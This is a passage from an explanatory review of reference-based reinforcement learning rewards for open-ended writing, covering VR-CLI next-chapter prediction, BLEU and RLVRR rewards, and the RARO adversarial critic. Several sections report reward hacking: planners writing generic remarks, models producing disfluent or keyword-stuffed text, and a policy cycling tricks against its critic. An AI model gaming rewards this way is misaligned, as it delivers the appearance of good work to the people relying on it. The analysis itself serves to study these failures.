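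*NOVER* is the strongest evidence that this might be possible. *NOVER* removed general-reasoning questions whose reference was only a number, a word or a single sentence, and its method still beat supervised fine-tuning by a wide margin. The method updates the model only on text the model wrote itself, with no supervised term for the reference, so training can't turn into supervised fine-tuning. Its accidental bonus for longer thoughts may also help. *NOVER* evaluates the model's own responses, while the February comparison measures only how well the model predicts the reference on long answers. A model could write better responses without getting better at predicting one particular response, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But several of *NOVER*'s tests still have definite answers, and its results on stories were well below those of the standard instruction-tuned model.

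One way to keep the thoughts useful is to count only the reference tokens that depend on them. Suppose a thought finds the key idea of a 500-token proof and raises the probability of each of 20 important tokens from 0.3 to 0.6. This adds 13.9 to the log-probability of the proof. But if the thought also makes each of the other 480 tokens 3% less likely, perhaps because it puts more text between the question and the answer, that subtracts 14.6. The thought then scores lower than an empty one, even though it contains the right idea. If the reward counted only the 20 important tokens, the thought would score 13.9 higher than an empty one.

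To find those tokens, a program can sample several thoughts and measure which parts of the reference change most in probability between them. This needs no extra judge and almost no extra computation, because training already calculates these probabilities. However, things other than reasoning can also change a token's probability. If some thoughts use the word "hence", they will probably make "hence" more likely in the proof. The program would then treat "hence" as an important token, which would bring back the repetition shortcut.

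## Does predicting a novel's next chapter teach a model to write?

A chapter of a novel runs to thousands of tokens and could have gone many other ways, so it should be a hard case for any reward based on the probability of a reference text. Gurung and Lapata tested such a reward in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (March 2025). A planner model writes a plan for the next chapter, and a generator model turns the plan into prose. They train only the planner, rewarding it based on how much its plan helps the generator predict the chapter that the novelist actually wrote.

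### The task and the reward

Gurung and Lapata call the task *next-chapter prediction*. The planner sees five kinds of information about the book, with these average lengths:

- a sketch of the overall story (787 tokens)
- a summary of the earlier chapters (676)
- character sheets for three main characters (2,073)
- the full text of the preceding chapter (2,466)
- a short synopsis of the next chapter (154)

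The planner writes out its reasoning about this material, then a plan. The generator receives the same material plus the plan. Both models start as copies of the same Qwen2.5 model, and the generator stays frozen throughout.

The reward is called VR-CLI, for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. If $x$ is the story information, $a$ the plan and $y$ the true next chapter, the improvement is

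$$I = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)} \times 100$$

where PPL is the generator's perplexity. Suppose the generator has a perplexity of 12.0 on the true chapter without a plan and 11.4 with one. The improvement is $0.6/12.0$, or 5%. The average log-probability per token has risen by $\log(12.0/11.4)$, about 0.051, which adds up to 128 over a chapter of 2,500 tokens. Because perplexity averages over tokens, the reward stays at a usable size where the probability of the whole chapter would be practically zero.

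An improvement of 5% would be exceptional. The trained planner averaged less than 2% in every genre, and the untrained planner averaged even less. Gurung and Lapata sampled 16 plans for each chapter partly to increase the chance that at least one would get a non-zero reward, so plans that helped too little evidently got no reward.

The perplexity without a plan matters only at that cut-off. Otherwise it cancels out under GRPO, like the baselines in RLP and RLPR, because it is the same for all 16 plans. Above the cut-off, the planner simply learns to minimize the generator's perplexity on the true chapter.

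In the experiments on proofs, the models' reasoning got shorter and they learned mainly to reproduce the reference. The planner's reasoning didn't shrink. With the larger model, it averaged 777 words before training and 796 after. One likely reason is that VR-CLI has no supervised term like JEPO's and keeps the generator frozen, so the reward can rise only if the plans help the generator predict the chapters better.

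VR-CLI also takes fairly little compute for text this long. Rewarding finished prose would require writing 16 chapters, or about 39,000 tokens, for every prompt. With VR-CLI, the generator only has to read the novelist's chapter once after each plan.

### What readers preferred

The data came from 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so the models were less likely to have seen them in pre-training. Gurung and Lapata used 22 for training, four for validation and four for testing. They excluded the first two and last two chapters of each book, along with very short and very long chapters, leaving 1,004 chapters for training and 181 for testing.

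They compared the trained planner with three alternatives: the generator without a plan, the generator with a plan from the untrained planner, and a generator with no planner that was given ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the training chapters. They tested all four setups with models of 7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Gurung and Lapata recruited judges through the survey site Prolific, all native English speakers who worked in creative writing. Each judge read the story information and two versions of the next chapter, then chose between the versions on five qualities and overall. A comparison took about half an hour, so the study is small, with 20 pairs of chapters for each pair of methods, each judged once.

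The table shows how often judges preferred the chapter with the trained plan, excluding ties. The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between judges, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It comes from a separate check in which three people judged each of 20 pairs.

| Quality | 7B, against no plan (%) | 7B, against untrained plan (%) | 3B, against no plan (%) | 3B, against untrained plan (%) | Agreement |
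|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 0.18 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 | 52.9 | 69.2 | 0.10 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 0.22 |
| Development | 52.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 0.19 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 0.06 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 62.5 | 0.21 |

Gurung and Lapata write that judges overwhelmingly preferred the 7B model's trained plans to all three alternatives. Their description fits the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which the trained planner won 18 times out of 20. But the fine-tuned generator was a weak baseline, because it had overfitted to its thousand training chapters and repeated itself even after an automatic filter removed the worst repetitions.

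The other two comparisons are much closer than they look as percentages. Against no plan, the trained planner had 13 wins, 4 losses and 3 ties. If judges had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Against the untrained plan, the comparison that isolates the effect of training, it had 11 wins, 6 losses and 3 ties, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

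The 7B model's trained plans did no better than no plan on plot, characters or development, although better planning ought to help plot most. Their large leads were in creativity and language, where the judges hardly agreed with one another. The plot results are also hard to reconcile. Judges preferred the plot with an untrained plan to the plot without one 72% of the time, and the trained plan's plot to the untrained plan's 62.5% of the time, but the trained plan roughly tied with no plan. These results look like noise, since each comparison had only 20 judgements.

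With the 3B models, the trained planner had nine wins and eight losses against no plan. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models are better at learning useful reasoning for this task. This is plausible, but two model sizes and so few judgements can't establish it.

The abstract says the effect is more pronounced in science fiction and fantasy. The average perplexity improvements with the 7B model give some support to this:

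| Genre | Gain from training (points) | Trained plan (%) | Untrained plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| Historical | 0.93 | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| Romance | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Fantasy | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.50 |

Historical fiction gained nearly as much from training as science fiction, and fantasy gained the least. Human judges preferred chapters written with the trained model's plan over chapters written without a plan in all five science fiction comparisons, which came from a single book. In fantasy, they preferred each four times.

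Gurung and Lapata also tested the reward more directly. Across 60 comparisons, plans with a larger perplexity improvement tended to lead to chapters that judges preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.33 ($p = 0.01$). The reward therefore seems to track something readers care about, but only weakly, accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation in the rankings. All of these comparisons were between machine-written chapters. Gurung and Lapata stopped including the novelist's real chapter because judges always preferred it in early trials.

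### What the plan contributes

Every version of the system, including the one without a plan, received the synopsis of the next chapter. The trained planner had no extra information, so it may have done better by restating the synopsis in a form the generator could use more easily. Planning ordinarily means deciding what happens next, and the synopsis had already settled much of that.

The 7B planner seems to have learned to repeat a lot of the story information in its working. Before training, about 39% of the three-word sequences in the working also appeared in the story information. After training, 70% did. Overlap with the character sheets grew most. Overlap with the synopsis, measured as the share of the working that matches it word for word and in order, rose only from 0.114 to 0.120. But the working is nearly 800 words long and the average synopsis only about 120, so this score could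 hardly go above 0.15. Most of the synopsis was probably in the working before training, though common words such as "the" inflate the score.

The chapters themselves didn't become more derivative to the same degree. About 77% of their three-word sequences were new, with or without training, and their length and vocabulary hardly changed. Gurung and Lapata found no statistically significant differences on these measures, except that the fine-tuned generator wrote shorter, more repetitive chapters. It is therefore unlikely that the judges simply preferred longer chapters or more varied words. There was a small increase in text that apparently came straight from the story information.

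The reward may still come mostly from guessing details. Suppose a plan mentions 11 specific things that turn up in the chapter, such as a holding cell or a character's brother, and raises the probability of each first mention from 0.001 to 0.1. Each one adds 4.6 to the log-probability, for a total of about 51. Over the average test chapter of 2,963 tokens, that lowers perplexity by 1.7%, the same reduction the trained planner achieved in science fiction. A plan could do this without any guidance on pacing or on why the scene matters. Adding a brilliant twist that the novelist didn't think of would lower the reward.

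In one of the paper's own examples, most people would rather write from the plan that earns the lower reward. In *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, residents of a home for unwed mothers cast a spell that transfers one girl's constant vomiting to their doctor. The untrained 7B planner tells these events in a sensible order, and its plan improves perplexity by 1.50%. The trained planner's plan improves perplexity by 2.58%. It also covers the spell, but then jumps to a character's reunion with her daughter, which seems to belong to the end of the novel, and repeatedly says that the chapter ends with a sense of closure.

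A few easy controls would have helped separate these explanations. The generator could have received a second copy of the synopsis, or a fixed paragraph of writing advice, in place of a plan. Removing the synopsis from every model's input would have tested whether the planner can work out what should happen. Without these controls, the experiments support only the narrower claim that training made the plans better at steering a frozen generator towards a known outline, and possibly towards chapters that readers like more.

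### Vague plans and a changed reward

In December 2025, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata returned to next-chapter prediction in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* and reported that the original reward led to repetitive reasoning and generic plans. Consistent with the writing-advice explanation, the planner had learned to write remarks that would suit almost any chapter, such as saying that the chapter is interesting. They call this a form of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs converge on a few patterns. It is also a mild case of reward hacking, since the remarks raised the reward without contributing to a plan. The remarks may push the generator towards the style of published fiction, which would make any real chapter slightly more probable.

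Their remedy is to check each plan against a second chapter $c^r$, picked at random from a different book:

$$R = I(x, y, a) - \gamma\, I(x, c^r, a)$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose a vague plan improves perplexity by 2.0% on the true chapter and 1.6% on the unrelated one. It earns $2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2$. A specific plan that improves the true chapter by 1.8% and makes the unrelated one 0.4% worse earns $1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0$. The original reward would have preferred the vague plan. All the plans in a group face the same unrelated chapter, so none of them gets an easier comparison than the others. Vagueness still pays, though, because a plan that helps both chapters equally keeps half of its reward.

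The change made the plans much more varied, raising the ratio of different words to total words from 0.046 to 0.136. In the working, the ratio rose from 0.072 to 0.087. Under the original reward, the plan for a chapter of *The God of the Woods* predicts that the reader will be eager to know what happens next, and twice calls the chapter important. Under the new reward, the plan has Louise in a holding cell, where an officer tells her that John Paul has accused her of involvement in a girl's disappearance and she answers sarcastically. The second plan is far better, but its working cites the synopsis as the source of the accusation. The new reward makes plans more specific, but this example doesn't show that the planner can invent a plot.

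Gurung and colleagues made this change because their paper is mainly about compressing reasoning, and generic reasoning would have been too easy to compress. Their method, LiteReason, lets a model skip some of its written reasoning. When the model writes a special tag, a small added network takes over for a few steps and feeds vectors back into the model in place of words. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model when to use the tag.

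| 7B planner | Average contrastive reward (%) | Average tokens of working |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.067 | 832 |
| Trained with written reasoning only | 0.666 | 721 |
| Trained with LiteReason | 0.478 | 193 |

LiteReason kept about 69% of the gain from ordinary training with roughly a quarter of the tokens, and it halved the number of tokens the model generated during training. The paper reports the gain from ordinary training as 894%, which is correct but so large mainly because the untrained planner started close to zero.

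They also repeated the human evaluation, again with 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The judges' preferences largely matched the reward ranking, with the ordinary trained planner first, LiteReason second and the rest well behind. This supports the earlier result, but it isn't a replication of the original VR-CLI because it comes from the same laboratory and uses a different reward. No independent group appears to have published a replication, or to have tried the method with many more books or a much larger model.

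The paper's other task, which has a definite answer, is to read a short story of about 900 tokens and decide whether someone has inserted a plot hole. Training with a plain right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 57% to 89%. LiteReason with an added length penalty reached 94%, with outputs averaging six tokens. That leaves room for little more than the answer, so the model did this without writing any reasoning, and it may have learned to recognize how the inserted errors look. An improvement on a checkable story task can therefore be weak evidence of better reasoning about stories.

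### Rewarding the plan or the prose

*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) relies on nearly the same assumption as VR-CLI. Its method starts with a prompt and a good finished story, then searches for the reasoning that gives the story the lowest perplexity. It uses the story to choose reasoning traces, while VR-CLI uses it to reward a planner. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that reasoning can make a story more predictable without being how anyone would write a good one.

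Better thinking can also help only so much. *R2-Write* (2026) compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series, with versions that answer without thinking. Reasoning improved scores on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than on mathematics. If much of the quality of fiction comes from the sentences, rewarding only the plan will not improve them, and Gurung and Lapata's training does not change the skill of the generator that writes them.

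The alternative is to reward the finished story, usually with a model judge. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge that explains why one story is better than another, based on qualities such as plot coherence and character development. *POLARIS* (2026) scores whole stories against a detailed rubric and also trains on human-written stories. The judge scores the human story too, and the update makes the model more likely to produce it, with a weight that starts low and grows. The writing model therefore learns from the novelist's sentences, which VR-CLI uses only to score plans.

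*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes the closest counterpart to next-chapter prediction, because its model also writes one chapter at a time. The model continues a story of up to nine earlier chapters. Three judges then score the new chapter and the accompanying update to the system's record of the story, and one of them looks for contradictions. There is no true chapter to compare against, so an unexpected turn isn't penalized merely for differing from one.

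Using judges reintroduces the risk that the policy learns to please them. Apparently to guard against this, the last system instructs its judges to treat the story as untrusted data and ignore any instructions in it. VR-CLI is safer in this respect because it scores plans against a novel that has already been written, which the planner can't influence. But the planner can still find shortcuts, as the vague plans showed, and VR-CLI can't detect that a chapter is dull.

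## Can overlap with a reference document measure a good answer?

A program can score a finished response without a judge by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference. Machine translation researchers have done this since 2002 with a formula called BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy). Using this score as a reward takes very little compute, and there is no judge for the policy to exploit. But a response can share its words with the reference and still be wrong, as in the bakery example, where a story shared all its words with the original but reversed its meaning.

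### How BLEU scores a response

BLEU breaks a response into *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from 1 to 4. For each length it uses a precision $p_n$, the share of the response's n-grams that also appear in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, so writing "the" twenty times doesn't help. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

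$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the response and $r$ the length of the reference. Without the penalty, four words copied from the reference would get a perfect score. If there are several references, an n-gram can match any of them.

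Suppose someone asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the reference is "The museum is not open on Mondays during the winter." One response is wrong because it leaves out "not": "The museum is open on Mondays during the winter." Another is correct but worded differently: "In winter, visitors find it closed on Mondays."

| | Wrong answer | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 9 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
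| Matching pairs | 7 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Matching runs of three | 5 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Matching runs of four | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 |

If any precision is zero, the whole score is zero, so programs usually smooth the counts. Adding 1 to both numbers in each of the first four rows gives the paraphrase a score of 0.18 and the wrong answer 0.70.

Researchers tried rewards of this kind years before ChatGPT. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), models trained on them learned to write disfluent text that maximized the score.

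### How often BLEU agrees with people

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea with modern models. The researchers took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbot responses, and left out ties. Other language models wrote the references. The researchers then checked how often the person had preferred the response with the higher BLEU score.

| How the winner is chosen | Agreement with people (%) |
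|---|---|
| Longer response | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72 |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

In *BLEUBERI*, BLEU did surprisingly well. It beat the length rule by 9 points, compared with 12.5 for the best reward model. One good reference gives most of that lead, and four more add only about 2 points. Averaging BLEU with a reward model gave better agreement than either alone, so the two probably make different mistakes. The paper's introduction gives the larger reward model's score as 75.6% instead of 77.6%, which makes BLEU look closer to it than it was.

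Gemini's references did worse than Claude's, probably because they were too long. They were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. On a larger sample of about 18,000 prompts, BLEU did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, where writers can express the same result in many ways.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, with eight responses per prompt. They trained on the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. The references came with the Tulu 3 training data and included human and machine writing. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of everyday requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

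| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU came fairly close to the reward model, and the random rewards show that the gains didn't come from GRPO alone. But supervised fine-tuning on the same references did better on both Qwen models when run for the same number of steps, and it doesn't require generating eight responses per prompt. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two kinds of training is strictly fair. Still, their results support replacing a reward model with BLEU more strongly than they support using reinforcement learning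 instead of supervised fine-tuning.

The models also showed no sign of learning to reason from BLEU. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-7B write a chain of thought before its response, its average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, although they also had to halve the batch size.

A program tested factual accuracy by splitting each response into separate claims and checking them against web search results. The BLEU-trained model beat the one trained with a reward model on two of three question sets and matched it on the third. This kind of check can give a high score to a response that doesn't answer the question. One question was how old the world's oldest verified living person is. The BLEU-trained model's response named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong birth date, wrongly described her as alive in October 2023, and never stated an age. The checker rejected only 3 of the 19 claims, partly because the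 response included claims that were unlikely to be wrong, such as that she lived through the Second World War.

Two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't seen the outputs before, also compared responses from the BLEU-trained model and the reward-model version on 120 prompts. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response better or tied on 67.5% of prompts, and the other on 52.5%. In the 63 cases where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34). The results suggest the two models are close, but the evaluation is too small and noisy to show that they are equally good.

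### Why such a crude measure can work

GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so BLEU can work as a reward without measuring absolute quality, as long as better responses usually overlap more with the reference. The starting models also make obvious mistakes. When asked for headlines about a new energy source, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote about a table of fruit, with computer code and a bit of Korean. Almost any reasonable set of headlines would share more words with the reference.

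Strong references help because they contain what a good response needs. One Chatbot Arena prompt asks for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The response with the higher BLEU score matched the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion, so n-gram overlap can reflect both format and facts.

BLEU should work less well as a reward as the model improves. Once all eight responses are on topic and correctly formatted, most of the remaining differences in BLEU come from word choice. GRPO then magnifies those differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses score 0.10 and half score 0.11, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0.10 and 0.90.

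Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, got much worse results with a similar reward. The reward, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. They trained Qwen models that could already follow instructions, using references from Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and web documents. GPT-4 rated 53.2% of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses as good before training and 40.7% after. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 38.9% to 8.8%. People, however, rated 41.7% of the larger model's responses as good after training, up from 37.8%, but found the responses generic and sometimes repetitive.

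The references are probably the main problem. If a model already writes better answers than the references, training it to resemble them will make its answers worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the same texts hurt the larger model even more, lowering the share of its answers that GPT-4 rated good to 14.1%.

However, a stronger reference writer doesn't always produce a better-trained model. In another experiment by Chang and colleagues, the model trained with Claude's references averaged 42.4, while the one trained with references from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 41.9. The model trained with Gemini's references averaged 34.6, barely above the untrained model's 34.3. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty probably rewarded the policy for filling the available space.

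### Ordered keywords and style checks

A score that counts every matching word gives "however" as much credit as the name of the right drug. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces a method called RLVRR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards, which is meant to count only the words that matter. Before training, GPT-4o-mini reads each question and lists the key points an answer should cover. For each point, it picks out short keywords from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text on average.

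During training, a program finds these keywords in the response and compares their order with the reference. If $K_z$ is the list of keywords for one key point as they occur in the reference, and $K_y$ is the list as they occur in the response, the score for that point is

$$\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z, K_y)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z),\, \text{len}(K_y)\big)}$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest run of keywords that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference mentions "Meta Platforms", "October 2021" and "metaverse", in that order. A response with the same three in the same order scores 1. Swapping the first two gives 2/3. Going through all three and then repeating them gives 3/6, because the longer list goes in the denominator. The content reward is the average over key points, using the best match among three references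 for each.

The final reward is the average of the content score and a style score. For the style score, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six small Python functions that check whether a response resembles the reference in length, headings, lists and similar features, and gives each function a weight.

The order and the denominator are crucial. When Jiang and colleagues counted only the share of keywords present, Qwen2.5-3B's average on five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it scored with no content reward. The model had learned to write very long responses to include more keywords. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes the same problem in emotion recognition. Its reward for matching emotion words led the model to produce long lists of them, so the researchers had to add length penalties.

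Choosing the right keywords mattered less. Picking 15% of the words at random, after removing common ones such as "the", still gave an average of 27.0, 4 points lower than with keywords chosen by GPT-4o-mini. Much of RLVRR's benefit seems to come from matching content words in order and checking the format.

### How RLVRR compares

The next table shows averages over the five benchmarks. One is scored out of 10 and the others out of 100, so the first hardly affects the average. All the reinforcement learning runs used 10,000 prompts.

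| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLPR (average probability of the reference) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

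With all three models, RLVRR outscores supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, although Jiang and colleagues claim that it performs substantially better. Its lead is clearer on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where Qwen2.5-3B averaged 70.0 with RLVRR and 66.6 after the larger supervised run. RLVRR leads the reward model by 2 to 2.5 points and RLPR by about 3.

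GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, and GPT-4.1-mini judged four of the five benchmarks. If the judge gives higher scores to text in the style of a related model, that would help every method that imitates the references, including supervised fine-tuning, but not the reward model. Comparing RLVRR with supervised fine-tuning is therefore more reliable than comparing it with the reward model, although RLVRR had three references per prompt.

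BLEU did far worse in Jiang and colleagues' experiments than in Chang and colleagues', and training with it made the Llama model slightly worse. One reason may be that Jiang and colleagues picked their prompts at random, while Chang and colleagues used the hardest ones. In Chang and colleagues' tests with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on hard prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on easy ones.

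RLVRR costs little to prepare and adds little training time. Preparing the extra references, keywords and style checks cost $21.36 in GPT-4o-mini fees. Each training step took 0.71% longer than with random rewards, compared with 8.28% longer for the reward model and 6.43% longer for RLPR.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether copying references makes a model repetitive by sampling five responses to each prompt and measuring how much they overlapped. The overlap score was 24.0 for RLVRR, 23.9 for the reward model and 23.7 for the standard instruction-tuned Qwen. These scores are practically the same, though the paper concludes that RLVRR increases diversity relative to other rewards. The measure also counts only shared wording, so five essays that make the same argument in different words would look diverse.

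### Improving one metric at the expense of others

If overlap metrics measured the quality of an answer, training on one of them should improve scores on the others about equally. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained IBM's Granite Speech 2B on the same task several times, each time with a different metric as the reward. The model listens to a recording and answers a question about it in writing. METEOR is another word-matching metric, which also gives credit for synonyms.

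| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.9 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| Reward: BLEU | 44.9 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 38.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| Reward: METEOR | 37.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 |

Each reward gave the best result on its own metric. All three also improved the other metrics over the untrained model, so the rewards have something in common. But compared with training on BLEU, training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L by only half a point and lowered BLEU by about 7 points and METEOR by about 9. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on those two metrics. So past a certain point, the model was learning the particular scoring formula.

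Elmakies and colleagues recommend BLEU because it gave the highest average across all the metrics. But those metrics measure similarity to a reference, and nobody rated the answers themselves, so the experiment can't show which model gave the best answers.

### Negations, false statements and better answers

All of these rules measure the meaning of a sentence poorly. Changing one word in the middle of an otherwise perfect 200-word copy of a reference lowers BLEU from 1 to about 0.99, whether the change replaces "big" with "large" or the right year with the wrong one. A judge that compares meanings could tell these two changes apart.

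RLVRR catches a wrong year if the year is a keyword, but it doesn't check the response's claims about the keywords. "Facebook never became Meta Platforms in October 2021, and it has no plans for a metaverse" contains all three keywords from the earlier example in the right order, so it gets a full content score. Jiang and colleagues report a real case of this kind of error. When they asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the BLEU-trained model answered no in a fluent paragraph that mentioned October 2021 and a new brand name. The RLVRR model answered correctly. But the model trained with a reward model also answered no, so this one example doesn't show that overlap caused the mistake.

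The rules can also penalize a response for adding useful information that the reference lacks. Suppose a response repeats the museum reference word for word and adds, "but the sculpture garden stays open and entry is free." If true, this would be useful to most visitors. But the extra words lower the precision, and BLEU falls from 1 to 0.46, below the 0.67 for the response that left out "not". RLVRR's content reward wouldn't change, because the addition contains no keywords. A style check on length could still lower the total, and nothing in the reward would encourage the model to mention the garden.

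## Can reference documents supply the grader?

BLEU gives a lower score to an answer that mentions the museum's free sculpture garden because it compares the answer with one particular text. A grader that had learned what good answers have in common could credit the addition. Developers can use expert documents to help build such a grader, either by training a critic to tell the experts' writing from the model's or by having a language model turn the documents into a *rubric*, a list of written criteria.

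### A critic that trains alongside the writer

RARO, short for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization, trains the critic and the policy together. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov introduced it in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) for tasks that have plenty of expert answers but no way to check a new one. A single language model plays both parts, and a training round goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of questions, each with an expert's answer.
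2. The policy writes several answers to each question, with a chain of thought before each one.
3. The critic reads the question, one of the policy's answers and the expert's answer, with no labels. It reasons about them, then picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
4. The policy earns 1 if the critic picked its answer, a smaller fixed amount for a tie, and 0 otherwise.
5. The critic judges a mixture of new pairs and pairs from earlier rounds. It earns 1 for picking the expert, a fixed amount for a tie, and 0 for picking the policy.
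6. One GRPO update trains the model on both jobs.

Suppose the policy writes four poems for one prompt and a tie is worth 0.6. The critic correctly identifies the expert's poem twice, declares one tie, and mistakes the policy's poem for the expert's once. The policy's poems get rewards of 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.4. RARO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.4, −0.4, +0.2 and +0.6.

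The theory comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. If $r_\phi(a, q)$ is the critic's reward for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters, Cai and colleagues show that the critic should move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi\, r_\phi(a, q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi\, r_\phi(a, q)\big]$$

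This raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers. If the policy's answers become indistinguishable from the expert's, the two terms cancel and the critic stops changing. But the derivation only covers a critic that takes one answer at a time. That version was unstable in practice, so Cai and colleagues switched to pairs of answers and added the tie option without extending the derivation.

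Ties matter most when the policy gets good. A critic that has to choose between two answers it can't tell apart will guess, which makes the policy's reward random. If it can declare a tie instead, every answer gets the same reward. The critic's reward for a tie determines how confident it must be to pick an answer. At 0.55, the best of the three values Cai and colleagues tried, the critic should pick one only if it is at least 55% confident. At 0.5 or below, it would never gain by declaring a tie, because guessing already earns 0.5 on average.

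Step 5 includes old pairs because, without them, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks. Each trick worked again once the critic had forgotten it.

### What RARO learned

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the "expert" solutions. In DeepMath, the model solves general mathematics problems. In the third task, it writes poems from a prompt, and GPT-5 scores each poem and compares it with the expert's.

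| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model (accuracy in %) | DeepMath, 7B model (accuracy in %) | Poetry, 7B model (score out of 100) | Poetry, 7B model (wins against the expert, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Preference training, expert's answer over the model's | 40.4 | 36.9 | 66.5 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 3.9 |
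| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
| RLVR with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – | – |

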